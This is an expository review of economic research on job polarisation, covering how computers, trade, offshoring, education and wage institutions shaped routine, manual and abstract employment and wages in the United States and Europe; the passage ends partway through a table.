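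Several other trends could also explain why service jobs grew in these places. One is immigration, since immigrants without college often take such jobs and may lower the price of services. Service jobs grew faster in zones with more immigrants, and controlling for immigration reduces the estimated effect of the routine share by about a quarter, from 0.192 to 0.148. This adjustment may be too large. If immigrants come because computers have raised the demand for services, immigration is part of how computers increase service jobs.

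Demand from richer households may also have created service jobs. Well-paid people eat out more and hire more cleaners, and those who work longer hours have less time for housework. But Autor and Dorn found that service jobs did not grow faster where pay at the 90th percentile rose most, after controlling for the share of routine jobs in each area. Service jobs grew more slowly where graduates increased their working hours most.

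Controlling for the starting ratio of graduates to non-graduates lowers the effect of the routine share to 0.118, the largest reduction from any single factor. New York and San Francisco had many clerks whose work computers could replace and many graduates who bought services. Displacement of clerks and demand from graduates are hard to separate as explanations even in principle, because demand for services in the model comes partly from people whom computers have made richer.

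The evidence for offshoring as a cause is weaker. The economists scored occupations as easier to offshore if they needed less face-to-face contact or on-site work. Zones with many such jobs also tended to have many routine ones (correlation 0.66), but the offshoring score did not predict the growth of service jobs, whether or not the regression included the routine share. The score measures which jobs firms could send abroad, so it does not capture how much offshoring took place.

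### Imports from China

The link between routine work and service jobs was about four times as strong in 2000–2005 as in the 1980s or 1990s. Imports from China also grew rapidly in 2000–2005. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) compared the effects of trade and technology in the same 722 zones.

Chinese goods rose from less than 0.2 per cent of American spending on goods in 1987 to 4.8 per cent in 2007. The three economists divided the growth in each industry's imports among zones according to each zone's share of the industry's workers. By this measure, imports grew by $3,490 per worker between 2000 and 2007 in Providence, an old manufacturing centre, and by only $490 in New Orleans, which made little that China also made. American demand could also have increased imports, so the economists predicted import growth from China's sales to eight other rich countries.

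The places that faced Chinese competition mostly differed from those with much routine work. Weighted by population, the correlation between exposure to Chinese imports and routine work was −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 in the 2000s. Chinese imports affected towns that made furniture, toys, clothes and shoes, industries that rely more on workers than on machinery. Routine work was most common in areas with heavily mechanised factories, such as those around the Great Lakes, and in large cities with many office jobs, such as New York and Chicago.

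The table compares zones at the 75th and 25th percentiles of each kind of exposure between 1990 and 2007. It gives the predicted difference per decade in the percentage of working-age adults in each kind of job, with standard errors in brackets.

| Jobs | More routine work | More Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +0.5 (0.4) | −0.2 (0.1) |
| Routine | −1.3 (0.4) | −0.5 (0.1) |
| Manual | 0.0 (0.2) | −0.2 (0.1) |
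| **All jobs** | **−0.8 (0.9)** | **−0.9 (0.2)** |

Imports reduced employment of every kind. About half of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports belonged to managers, engineers, clerks and others away from the production line, because everyone at a factory loses their job when it closes. Imports also reduced manual employment outside manufacturing, so they cannot explain why service jobs grew. Computers affected particular occupations across industries, removing production jobs in factories and clerical jobs in offices. Within manufacturing, these effects were largest in the 1980s and smallest in the 2000s, while outside it they kept growing.

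Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded that trade lowers total employment and technology does not. The conclusion about trade is secure, but the one about technology rests on a wide margin of error, since the central estimate for routine work is almost as large as the one for imports. The loss was clear for women, whose employment rate fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade in the more routine zone. Nearly all of the women affected left the labour force instead of looking for work.

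The finding of no effect on manual jobs fits poorly with the claim that displaced clerks become cleaners. The earlier paper measured service jobs as a share of the hours worked by people without college. If a typist loses her job and stops working, that share rises even if nobody hires another cleaner. The later paper measured jobs as a share of all working-age adults, and by that measure manual work grew no faster where routine work disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because the later estimates start in 1990 and combine service jobs with crafts, repair and farming. Even so, it leaves unclear how many displaced workers moved into lower-paid jobs and how many stopped working.

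### Factories before computers

Bárány and Siegel, in *Job Polarization and Structural Change* (2018), proposed an explanation that does not depend on computers. They argued that polarisation in the United States began in the 1950s and came from the long shift of employment from manufacturing to services.

One proposed mechanism resembles Baumol's. For example, an economy might have 100 workers, half in factories and half in services, who each produce one unit a day, and consumers who always want equal amounts of goods and services. If factory productivity doubles, about 33 workers can make 67 units of goods while the other 67 provide 67 units of services, so about 17 workers move from factories to services. If factory jobs pay middling wages, and services employ both low-paid cleaners and highly paid doctors, this shift reduces the share of middle-wage jobs.

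In the figures that Autor and Dorn collected for 1950 to 1980, wages across broad occupational groups were polarising a generation before the personal computer. Real hourly pay rose by about 86 per cent in service occupations and 84 per cent among managers and professionals, but by only 55 per cent among machine operators and 52 per cent in clerical and sales jobs. Employment did not polarise, at least by occupation. Service occupations' share of employment fell from 10.7 to 9.9 per cent, clerical and sales jobs grew, and most of the gain went to managers and professionals.

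A shift between sectors explains less after 1980. Most of the decline in routine work that Autor, Levy and Murnane measured took place within industries, and many of the clerks who lost their jobs had never worked in manufacturing. In the commuting zones, controlling for unemployment and the decline of local manufacturing reduces the coefficient linking routine work to service jobs only from 0.192 to 0.170. The two explanations are harder to separate inside factories, because manufacturing became more productive partly by replacing routine workers with machines.

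## Evidence from Britain and continental Europe

The American tests compared places within one country. European evidence allows comparisons between countries that could buy the same computers but set wages differently. If cheap computing alone reduces the share of middle-ranked jobs, that share should have fallen in most of these countries. The findings depend partly on how researchers rank jobs, which they still disagree about.

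### Lovely and lousy jobs in Britain

Goos and Manning used two British surveys. The New Earnings Survey collected data from employers each April on the pay, hours and occupation of everyone whose National Insurance number ended in 14. It missed many part-timers and people who had just changed jobs, so they also used the Labour Force Survey, which was smaller but closer to a random sample. They ranked about 370 occupations by median hourly wage in 1979 and divided the ranking into ten groups, each with a tenth of all workers. By 1999 the share of employment had risen greatly in the top two groups, risen less in the bottom group and fallen in the middle.

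They also fitted a curve to the individual occupations:

growth in log employment = constant − 4.54 × w + 2.11 × w²

Here w is the logarithm of the occupation's median hourly wage in 1979. The curve reaches its lowest point at about £2.94 an hour, close to the overall median of £3.05. The equation predicts that, relative to a job at that point, employment grew by about 37 per cent in a job that paid £2 and about 80 per cent in one that paid £5, so the curve looks more like a J than a U.

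The shape held when Goos and Manning counted hours instead of people, and when they looked only at men. For women it was clear only when they divided occupations further by industry. It was also weaker when they ranked jobs by pay at the end of the period, which cut the share of workers on the falling part of the curve from 53 to 30 per cent.

The table shows some of the occupations that grew and shrank.

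| Occupation | Median hourly wage, 1979 | Workers, 1979 | Workers, 1999 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants | £2.35 | 104,000 | 539,000 | +419% |
| Software engineers | £5.01 | 34,000 | 172,000 | +405% |
| Educational assistants | £2.27 | 45,000 | 174,000 | +286% |
| Sales assistants | £1.94 | 954,000 | 1,321,000 | +38% |
| Cleaners | £2.13 | 855,000 | 649,000 | −24% |
| Grinding-machine setters and operators | £3.56 | 56,000 | 8,000 | −86% |
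| Coalface miners | £5.24 | 76,000 | 5,000 | −93% |

Software engineers and machine operators fit the hypothesis well. The number of cleaners fell by a quarter, which does not fit, because cleaning is a standard example of work that computers cannot do. Coalface miners earned more than software engineers, and their jobs disappeared when Britain closed most of its pits.

Growth in low-paid jobs was also narrow, with care assistants accounting for most of it. The ten lowest-paid sizeable occupations, which include sales assistants and cleaners, employed 10.5 per cent of workers in 1979 and 10.8 per cent in 1999. Adding care assistants, who earned slightly more, raises these shares to 10.9 and 12.7 per cent. In the American commuting zones, growth in the employment of health aides was not linked to routine work, so the growth of care work in Britain may also have had little to do with computers.

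The evidence on clerks is stronger. The share of employment in clerical and secretarial jobs fell by 5.4 percentage points through changes within industries, as the routine hypothesis predicts. But the economy's shift towards services, which employ many clerks, added 3.3 points, so the total fall of 2.1 points understates the decline within industries.

Goos and Manning then estimated how much the changing mix of jobs had added to wage inequality. To change the mix without changing the pay in any job, they took the workers of 1976 at their 1976 wages and weighted each by how much employment in their job had grown by 1995. If the number of care assistants had doubled, for example, each care assistant in the 1976 sample would count twice.

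Goos and Manning used two measures of wage inequality. The log 50/10 gap is the logarithm of the median wage divided by the wage at the 10th percentile, and the log 90/50 gap is the logarithm of the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the median wage. Reweighting reproduced 33 per cent of the rise in the lower gap between 1976 and 1995 and 54 per cent of the rise in the upper one. In the version they published in 2007, they give these shares as one-third and one-half.

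When Goos and Manning also let the median wage in each job change as it actually had, the figures rose to 51 and 79 per cent. Part of this comes from the falling relative pay of the worst jobs, which the routine hypothesis does not explain. They checked whether women's entry into the labour market had increased the supply of workers to bad jobs, but changes in the age and sex of the workforce produced a curve less than a fifth as steep as the real one. They suggested weaker unions, lower minimum wages and welfare benefits tied to prices instead of wages as possible causes, and left testing these to later work.

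### One model for sixteen countries

In *Explaining job polarization*, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) extended the study of job polarisation to 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. They had data on only 21 broad occupations, which they ranked by average wage across all the countries. A single ranking fits the countries reasonably well, because the rank correlation of occupational wages between any two of them was at least 0.79.

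In their model, each industry combines many tasks. Each task needs workers from one occupation and another input, which can be a machine or a worker abroad. This gives an equation for hours worked:

log N = log Y + η log c − [1 − κ(1 − η)] log w + (1 − η)(1 − κ)(γ_R R + γ_F F) × t + constant

N is the hours worked in one occupation in one industry, Y is the industry's output, c is its cost per unit of output, w is the occupation's wage and t is the year. R is the occupation's routine task intensity, and F is its offshorability, or how easily firms could send the work abroad. κ is the share of domestic labour in the cost of a task, and η is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. γ_R and γ_F measure how the price trend of the other input varies with R and F. γ_R is negative if machines get cheaper faster in routine occupations, and γ_F is negative if foreign labour gets cheaper faster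 in offshorable ones.

If bookkeeping software gets cheaper, firms use more software and fewer bookkeepers for each set of accounts, but they also want more bookkeeping. When η is below 1, the first effect is larger and bookkeepers' hours fall.

The model also predicts that employment will move between industries, because costs fall most in those that use a lot of routine work. Goos and colleagues estimated η at about 0.9, and found that a 1 per cent price cut raises an industry's sales by only 0.42 per cent. On these estimates, an insurer whose costs fall by 10 per cent needs about 9 per cent less non-routine work for a given output, because cheaper routine input replaces some of it. Its sales rise by about 4 per cent, so it employs roughly 5 per cent fewer managers and cleaners. Employment shifts towards industries such as care and restaurants, where costs have fallen less.

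If one occupation was one standard deviation more routine than another, its hours fell by 0.93 per cent a year relative to the other's (standard error 0.13), or about 15 per cent over 17 years. The next table compares the actual change in each group's share of hours, in percentage points, with the change the model predicts from routineness alone.

| Occupations | Actual | Predicted | Actual, within industries | Predicted, within | Actual, between industries | Predicted, between |
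|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 highest-paid | +5.6 | +4.5 | +3.1 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| 9 middling | −9.3 | −6.8 | −4.8 | −3.7 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| 4 lowest-paid | +3.7 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +0.1 | +2.0 | +2.3 |

The model reproduces 79 per cent of the growth at the top, 74 per cent of the decline in the middle and 65 per cent of the growth at the bottom. However, it predicts almost none of the growth of low-paid work within industries. Its success at the bottom comes from faster growth in industries that employ many low-paid workers.

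Combining occupations into three groups also hides some large errors. The model predicts that drivers would gain 1.3 points, but they lost 0.5. It predicts that office clerks would lose 3.6 points, but they lost 2.1. It predicts a gain of 0.4 points for a group of basic service jobs that includes cleaners, but the group gained 2.0.

The equation contains no measure of computers. It multiplies each occupation's routine score by the passage of time, so anything that steadily reduced employment in routine occupations would count as technology. In *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2014) used data on investment in information and communication technology by industry in the United States, Japan and nine European countries from 1980 to 2004. In industries where this investment grew faster, the share of total pay going to highly educated workers rose more and the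 share going to middle-educated workers fell more. The least educated workers' share changed little. They estimated that technology accounted for up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers.

This is more direct evidence that computers reduce demand for workers with a middle level of education. It gives less support to the claim that demand also grows at the bottom, because demand for the least educated did not clearly rise. The evidence is also about education rather than pay, and workers with a middle level of education need not have middle-paid jobs.

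*The March of the Techies* uses firm records covering the entire French private sector from 1994 to 2007. It reports that employment shifted from middle-wage occupations to high-wage and low-wage ones. Some of this shift happened within firms, but most of it happened because firms with few middle-wage jobs grew relative to firms with many.

### Could the work have gone abroad?

Offshoring could produce the same pattern, since in the task models it affects wages the same way automation does. To separate the two, Goos and colleagues needed a measure of offshorability that did not simply repeat the routine score. They used Blinder and Krueger's measure, which relies on trained coders' judgements of how easily firms could move each occupation abroad.

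They checked these judgements against press reports of European companies moving work abroad between 2002 and 2008, and identified the occupations affected in 415 cases. One report described an Austrian factory moving production of car seat belts to the Czech Republic and Poland. The coders' scores predicted the real cases better than three alternative measures did. Whether a job required workers to be on site did not help to predict offshoring, perhaps because a company can move the whole site.

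The routineness and offshorability of occupations have a correlation of 0.46. When Goos and colleagues left routineness out of their analysis, occupations one standard deviation more offshorable lost 0.40 per cent of their hours a year. When they included both, along with wages, the loss associated with routineness was 1.06 per cent a year and offshorability had no detectable effect.

Offshorability alone predicts 62 per cent of the growth at the bottom, but only 28 per cent of the decline in the middle and 6 per cent of the growth at the top. These figures cannot be added to those for routineness, because each score picks up part of the other's effect. Offshorability is most accurate for machine operators, where it predicts a loss of 1.8 points against an actual 1.6, and inaccurate for office clerks, where it predicts a loss of only 0.4. Offshoring may therefore have contributed substantially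 to the decline of factory work, but it explains the decline of clerical work poorly.

### Upgrading instead of polarisation

Several researchers, many of them sociologists, describe the same decades as a period of upgrading, in which employment grew most in the best jobs and least in the worst, as the theory of skill-biased technological change predicts.

In *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017) used their own task measures and found, contrary to the usual claim, that routine work was not concentrated in middle-skill jobs. Jobs with less routine work and jobs with more cognitive work both tended to be higher-paid, and higher-paid jobs were expanding in most European countries. If routine content falls steadily as skill rises, machines that replace routine work will shrink the worst jobs most, so routine-biased and skill-biased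 change will have much the same effect. Some countries polarised between 1995 and 2007, but Fernández Macías and Hurley conclude that technology was not the main reason.

Both their result and the opposing one depend on how routine work was measured. In an earlier version of their study, Goos and colleagues used task scores from O*NET, which put office clerks among the less routine occupations. In 2014 they used the older Dictionary scores, which led their model to predict a larger loss for office clerks than for any other occupation.

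In *The Polarization Myth*, Oesch and Piccitto (2019) questioned the ranking of occupations by pay. They followed employment in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015, ranking occupations by earnings, education, prestige and job satisfaction. Employment in Germany, Spain and Sweden upgraded on all four rankings. In the United Kingdom, it polarised when they ranked occupations by earnings but upgraded on the other three rankings. In *Are intermediate jobs disappearing?*, they report that high-quality jobs grew from 20 to 30 per cent of employment in these countries.

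They also argue that polarisation would have been surprising in Western Europe. Labour-intensive mass production was moving to poorer countries, and the supply of workers with middle and high qualifications was growing quickly. Both trends should have reduced employment in low-skilled jobs.

The disagreement with Goos and colleagues is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. In all four countries, the employment shares of production workers and office clerks fell while those of managers and professionals rose, as the routine hypothesis predicts. The studies disagree about where the declining jobs stood in the ranking and whether the jobs below them grew. *Routine-Biased Technological Change Does Not Always Lead to Polarisation*, which covers ten OECD countries from 1995 to 2013, distinguishes the technological change from polarisation in its title.

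### Britain ranked twice

British figures show how a different ranking can reverse the conclusion. The table below uses Goos and Manning's data for nine broad groups of occupations between 1979 and 1999.

| Occupations | Median hourly wage, 1979 | Change in share of employment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | £5.91 | +3.7 |
| Managers and administrators | £4.12 | +5.6 |
| Associate professionals and technicians | £3.82 | +4.5 |
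| Craft workers | £3.28 | −7.9 |
| Plant and machine operatives | £3.06 | −5.2 |
| Clerical and secretarial workers | £2.84 | −2.1 |
| Personal and protective services | £2.67 | +3.5 |
| Other, mostly manual, occupations | £2.56 | −3.4 |
| Sales workers | £2.13 | +1.3 |

If we rank the groups by pay and combine them in threes, the top gains 13.8 points and the middle loses 15.2. The bottom gains only 1.4, so the pattern barely counts as polarisation.

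Machine operatives earned more than workers in personal and protective services, but many factory jobs required no qualifications. Ranking occupations by qualifications instead of pay might therefore make these two groups change places and leave the others where they are.

| | Ranked by pay | Ranked by qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Top three groups | +13.8 | +13.8 |
| Middle three groups | −15.2 | −6.5 |
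| Bottom three groups | +1.4 | −7.3 |

The second column shows upgrading even though no worker has changed jobs. The swap is hypothetical, but it produces the same contrast that Oesch and Piccitto found for the United Kingdom in a later period.

Ranking jobs by pay is the better way to judge whether someone who loses a factory job can find another at a similar wage. For that person, a new job in a care home is a step down in pay even if it requires a certificate. Ranking them by education is better for judging whether the economy needs more schooling.

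A ranking by pay also depends on whose pay it uses. *Job Polarisation in the UK* ranked jobs by what its cohort earned at 23, when junior clerical and sales staff were near the bottom and skilled manual workers were second only to managers in large organisations. Between 1981 and 2004, junior clerical and sales jobs fell from 29 to 16 per cent of the cohort's jobs, and skilled manual jobs fell from 15 to 7 per cent. The decline of routine work therefore appeared at both ends of the ranking. Some of these workers had been promoted, but the example shows that clerical jobs are not always in the middle of a pay ranking.

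### Definitions, dates and places

Researchers also differ in what they count as polarisation. In the 2011 version of their study, Goos and colleagues reported that low-paid occupations had gained relative to middling ones in all 16 countries. This is a weaker condition than a rise in the low-paid share. For example, low-paid jobs could fall from 25 to 24 per cent of employment while middling jobs fall from 45 to 38 per cent and high-paid jobs rise from 30 to 38 per cent. Low-paid jobs would have gained relative to middling ones, but the change could also be counted as upgrading, because only the high-paid share rose.

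Broad occupational categories add to the uncertainty. Low-paid occupations' share of employment grew by 3.7 percentage points across the 16 countries, and "personal and protective service workers" accounted for 2.4 of those points. This category combines care assistants with better-paid workers such as police officers. Because the data divide employment into only 21 occupations, it is not possible to tell which of these jobs grew.

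The choice of years matters most for the low-paid share, which rose by 1.6 percentage points in the 2011 version, whose data end in 2006, and by 3.7 points in the 2014 version, whose data end in 2010. The later study also used different German data, so the extra years may not account for the whole difference. But those years include the financial crisis, which badly affected some manual trades. The Resolution Foundation's *Looking through the hourglass* (2015) found that construction's share of British employment fell sharply after 2007, in contrast to its longer-run trend, and attributed this to the crisis.

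Goos and colleagues checked for such effects and found that low-paid jobs grew relative to middle-paid ones fairly steadily from year to year, and that the effect of routineness was almost the same in the 2000s as in the 1990s. A recession therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, but it can make the growth in low-paid jobs look larger than it would over a longer period.

Newer research studies regions and cities within countries. In *Uneven shifts*, Morris and Oesch (2025) trace occupational change across the regions of France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2018. Oesch, Morris and Westenberger (2025) examine the ten largest cities in Germany and the United Kingdom from 1991 to 2021. They revisit the sociologist Saskia Sassen's 1991 prediction that large cities would gain both well-paid professionals and low-paid service workers while losing jobs in between.

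National figures can conceal such a split. Suppose a fifth of a country's workers are in its large cities, where the share of low-paid jobs rises by 2 points, while elsewhere it falls by 2 points. The national share falls by 1.2 points, so the country appears to upgrade even though its cities polarise. Both studies use broad classes of occupation, so their results are not directly comparable with charts that rank jobs by wage.

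### Wage floors or more graduates?

In the 2011 study, Goos and colleagues found that routine and offshorable occupations in Europe lost employment, but their wages grew no more slowly than wages in other occupations. They suggested that minimum wages and collective bargaining had prevented relative wages from adjusting, especially in the middle and at the bottom of the wage distribution.

That is plausible, but steady wages don't prove it. In Acemoglu and Autor's model, relative wages also change little if displaced workers can move easily into other tasks. The European wage data were also poor, with small samples and some years missing.

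Institutions such as wage floors could also affect which jobs exist. A café that has to pay waiters a high wage may hire none and serve customers at the counter instead. If high wage floors prevent low-paid service jobs from being created in this way, the result would be upgrading rather than polarisation. Oesch and Rodríguez Menés (2011), in *Upgrading or Polarization?*, tested this explanation alongside skill-biased change, routine-biased change and the supply of skills in Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland. They found large-scale upgrading that closely matched the expansion of education.

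A comparison of Britain and Denmark also points to education. In *Welfare regimes and change in the employment structure* (2015), Oesch reports that low-end service jobs grew in Britain but not in Denmark. Yet unemployment among people with little education halved in both countries between 1995 and 2008. If wage floors had simply blocked these jobs in Denmark, such people should have had trouble finding work there. Oesch's explanation is that rising education left fewer people looking for low-skilled jobs.

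A growing supply of graduates can also raise the share of high-paid jobs without any new technology. Suppose that 60 per cent of graduates and 15 per cent of other workers have managerial or professional jobs. If graduates grow from 20 to 40 per cent of the workforce and these proportions stay the same, the share of such jobs rises from 24 to 33 per cent. For this to happen, employers must still want the extra managers and professionals or be able to hire them at lower wages, so the effects of supply and demand are hard to separate.

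Salvatori thinks the supply of skilled workers was important to job polarisation in Britain. High-skill occupations kept growing there in the 2000s while their growth stalled in the United States, although firms in both countries could buy the same technology. Salvatori doubts that technology was the main driver of British polarisation, both because of this difference and because of how occupational wages behaved.

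The 16-country study contains another hint that national differences matter. Routine occupations lost about 1.3 per cent of their hours a year for each standard deviation of routineness in a northern group of countries, 1.0 per cent in southern Europe, and only 0.5 per cent in a central group that included Germany and France. Goos and colleagues saw only limited evidence of differences between countries, but the northern effect is more than twice the central one. This comparison does not show whether bargaining or wage floors were responsible, because the northern group combines Britain and Ireland with the Nordic countries, which have very different wage institutions.

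## What happened to routine workers and their wages

Employment shares don't show what happened to individual workers. If clerical work falls from 20 to 15 per cent of employment, clerks may have become managers or cleaners or retired early, or fewer people may have become clerks in the first place. Most evidence on polarisation comes from surveys that sample different people each time, which can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, economists need records that follow the same people for years.

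### Who left, and what they earned

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) uses data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has tracked the same American families since 1968. The paper's sample covers about 6,000 male household heads of prime working age between 1976 and 2007.

If people choose jobs by comparative advantage, the most and least able workers should be more likely to leave routine work than those in between. A clerk who is slow at paperwork gives up little by becoming a caretaker, and one who is good at analysis gains by moving into management, while a clerk of middling ability has the least reason to leave. *How automation and other forms of IT affect the middle class* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2017) reports that the men in the panel had followed this pattern since at least the 1990s, with the most able tending to move up into abstract work and the least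 able into non-routine manual work.

As in the earlier example of the three clerks, this sorting makes an occupation's average wage a poor guide to what it pays for a given level of ability. Cortes avoided this problem by tracking changes in each man's wage while he stayed in one occupation. If his ability stays the same, a change in his wage reflects a change in what the occupation pays for that ability. Measured this way, the premium for routine work over non-routine manual work fell by 17 per cent between 1976 and 2007, while the premium for abstract work rose by 25 per cent. However, if managers learn more on the job than clerks do, this method will mistake their growing skill for a rise in what management pays.

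Men who left routine jobs did better in the long run than men who stayed. Cortes, in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, found that the stayers' wages grew more slowly than even those of men who moved to lower-skilled manual jobs. But many switchers earned less in the year after the move, and about a third of routine workers have almost no savings to get them through a bad year.

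This wage comparison should be read cautiously as evidence that routine workers would gain by leaving their jobs. Men who switch jobs often do so because they have received a good offer, and a machinist who loses his job and never works again has no later wage to compare. A sample of male household heads also includes few secretaries, although clerical work makes up much of routine employment.

*Where do workers from declining routine jobs go and does migration matter?* uses Finnish records covering the whole population. It reports that routine manual workers were more likely to end up in low-paid manual jobs or unemployment, while routine cognitive workers were more likely to move up into abstract work. The move from machine operator to cleaner may therefore be more typical than the move from clerk to cleaner that often appears in the models. Moving to cities and heavily industrialised regions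 seemed to reduce workers' losses.

### The clerks who were never hired

An occupation can shrink through reduced hiring alone. Suppose an economy has 1,000 clerks, a tenth of its clerks leave the occupation each year for ordinary reasons, and employers hire 100 new ones. If employers cut hiring to 70 a year, there would be about 805 clerks after ten years, even though the cut has not forced anyone out of a job.

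The US Current Population Survey covers each household for only eight months within a 16-month span, too short to follow a career. But it includes some 60,000 people a month, enough to measure how often people of a given age and education move between jobs, unemployment and inactivity. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) found that changes in these rates explained most of the fall in routine employment, while changes in the population's age and education explained relatively little. Most of the fall since the late 1980s came from fewer people entering routine jobs, especially from unemployment or from outside the labour force. People in their twenties and early thirties accounted for most of the change.

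Jaimovich and Siu also describe their 2017 study with Cortes of the groups that lost the most routine work. Routine manual jobs declined most among young and prime-aged men with no more than a high-school diploma. The loss of routine cognitive jobs fell overwhelmingly on young and prime-aged women with a high-school diploma or slightly more education. These groups account for the entire fall since the late 1980s in the shares of prime-aged Americans who were working or looking for work. To a slightly lesser extent, they also account for the growth of non-routine manual employment.

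So some of these people took low-paid work and others did not work at all, which fits the evidence that women left the labour force in commuting zones with a high share of routine jobs. But "account for" here means only that the fall in employment occurred in the same groups that lost routine jobs. Anything else that made work scarcer or less attractive for people without degrees would show up in those groups too.

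The most detailed evidence comes from France, where Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polarization*, followed about 1.9 million workers through administrative records from 1984 to 2021. The routine share of French employment was roughly flat until 1994 and then fell steadily. Before 1994, more people moved from non-employment into routine jobs than the other way, which added about 0.25 percentage points a year to the routine share. The net flow then reversed, subtracting about 0.1 points a year. The change was concentrated in office work, where the net inflow dropped from 0.80 points a year to 0.04.

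Routine workers left for non-employment at a lower rate after 1994, but the rate of entry into routine work fell by more in absolute terms. The net flow from routine into abstract jobs was about 0.5 points a year in both periods, and people without a college degree made up 76 per cent of it. Manual work grew because people entered it from non-employment, even though it lost more workers to other occupations than it gained from them.

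Cerina and colleagues conclude that the French data show no displacement of routine workers into manual jobs. The American figures point to the same collapse in entry into routine jobs as in France, so the result seems unlikely to be due to France's strict dismissal laws, which make it cheaper for employers to stop hiring than to lay people off. The records omit the self-employed, so the study counts them as non-employed, but the main findings held after a correction for this.

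These results matter more for identifying who loses from the decline in routine work than for the theory. The task models treat a 45-year-old clerk who becomes a cleaner the same as a 25-year-old who would once have become a clerk but starts as a cleaner, because both add one person to cleaning. For the people concerned, the difference is large. The 25-year-old never had the clerical job, so studies of displaced clerks will miss the loss, and retraining schemes for displaced clerks will not cover that person.

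### Did the jobs go in recessions?

Jaimovich and Siu used monthly US figures from 1967 to 2017 and found that 88 per cent of the loss in routine employment per head occurred within twelve months of a recession. Routine jobs came back quickly after recessions until the late 1980s, but have not done so since.

The loss of routine jobs in recessions may explain jobless recoveries, in which output grows again but employment hardly does. American employment used to grow by a little over 5 per cent in the two years after a recession's low point, but after 1990 it grew by just under 1 per cent. If recessions destroy routine jobs for good, and the people who held them need time to find a different kind of work, employment should recover slowly.

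Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015) reached a similar result without using task scores. They grouped occupations by how their employment moved over the business cycle and found that the pattern broke around 1990. They estimate that without the break, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after each of the next three recessions.

The concentration of routine job losses in recessions is weaker evidence about technology than it looks, because a steady technological decline can produce the same pattern. Suppose computers reduce routine employment by 1 per cent a year, while the business cycle adds 1 per cent in each of four good years and takes away 4 per cent in a bad one. Routine employment then stays flat in the good years, falls by 5 per cent in the bad year and never recovers. Polarisation can therefore make recoveries jobless even if firms don't automate more in recessions.

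In *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan also objected that recessions hit workers at all skill levels at about the same time, including the highly skilled, who suffered particularly in the last two downturns the study covered. Middle-skill workers are also concentrated in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in almost any recession, regardless of computerisation.

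Graetz and Michaels (2016), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, looked for jobless recoveries in other rich countries, where firms had bought the same computers and such recoveries should also have appeared if computers caused them. They examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries. Output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Routine-intensive industries had deeper recessions than others, but this was already true before 1985 and did not get worse. During recoveries, workers with a middle level of education did no worse in routine-intensive industries than in other industries.

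When they analysed the United States alone, they found the pattern that Jaimovich and Siu had described. Their study therefore implies that technology alone doesn't explain the American pattern and that something particular to the United States must have contributed. They mention extended unemployment benefits and the decline of unions as possible causes. Their test is limited because an industry can replace clerks with analysts without changing its total employment. They also found some evidence that industries that used a lot of information technology hired more slowly in the first year of recovery.

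### Why wages did not follow

If demand fell in the middle and rose at both ends, pay should have moved the same way. This happened in the upper half of the American wage distribution, where the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew by about 20 log points, or 22 per cent, between 1973 and 2004. In the lower half, the gap between the median and the 10th percentile stopped growing in the late 1980s and then narrowed somewhat. Wage polarisation was clear mainly in the 1990s, whereas employment polarised for decades. In Jaimovich and Siu's figures, the non-routine manual share of employment hardly changed between 1982 and 2002, then rose by about 10 per cent by 2017, after low wages had stopped catching up with the median.

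Sceptics conclude that changes in the mix of occupations do not drive wages. They argue that the decline of middle-wage occupations cannot explain why inequality started to rise around 1980, because these occupations' share of employment has fallen since the 1950s, including in periods when inequality was stable. Changes in the minimum wage match the timing of changes in inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution more closely. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose, then increased it four times by 1997.

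Hunt and Nunn object to using occupations at all. They sorted individual American workers into bands by real hourly wage and found that the share in the middle bands had fallen and the share at the top had risen strongly. The share at the bottom had also fallen slightly, whereas polarisation would have raised it. Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux (2021) summarise Hunt and Nunn's argument in *Routine-biased technological change and wages by education level*: wages differ much more within occupations than between them, so a chart of occupational averages leaves out most wage inequality.

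Defenders of the hypothesis have two replies about measurement. The first is that selection distorts average wages, a problem Cortes addressed by following individuals. Boehm (2012) instead compared two generations in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The survey recorded several kinds of talent before people had settled into an occupation, so Boehm could estimate how the return to a talent for clerical work, for example, had changed, regardless of who ended up doing that work. Estimates of this kind show a strong rise in the price of low-skill work relative to middle-skill work, which does not appear in average wages.

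The other reply is that workers can overtake one another. If a cleaner's hourly pay rises by 15 per cent from $9 and a clerk's falls by 10 per cent from $10, the cleaner then earns $10.35 and the clerk $9. Pay has moved as the hypothesis predicts, but the lower wage is still $9 and the higher one has risen, so a chart of wage percentiles would show the bottom falling behind. Percentiles therefore can't refute a change in what occupations pay, though they are still the right measure of how poor the poorest workers are.

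Bosquet and colleagues accept that occupations explain little of wage inequality, but they deny that this clears technology. They compared American commuting zones between 1970 and 2010, using each zone's industries in 1960 to predict how much routine work it would have. Where the initial routine share was 5.7 percentage points higher, wages over the next decade grew 3.3 per cent less for people who had never been to college and 2.5 per cent less for people with fewer than four years of college. People with four-year degrees lost little or nothing. (Without the prediction from 1960, the estimated losses are only about a third as large or less.)

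They then divided the losses into two parts. The first comes from people moving into worse-paid occupations or industries, and the second from falling pay within occupations and industries. We can do the same for 100 invented workers without degrees:

| | Clerks | Clerks' wage | Cleaners | Cleaners' wage | Average wage |
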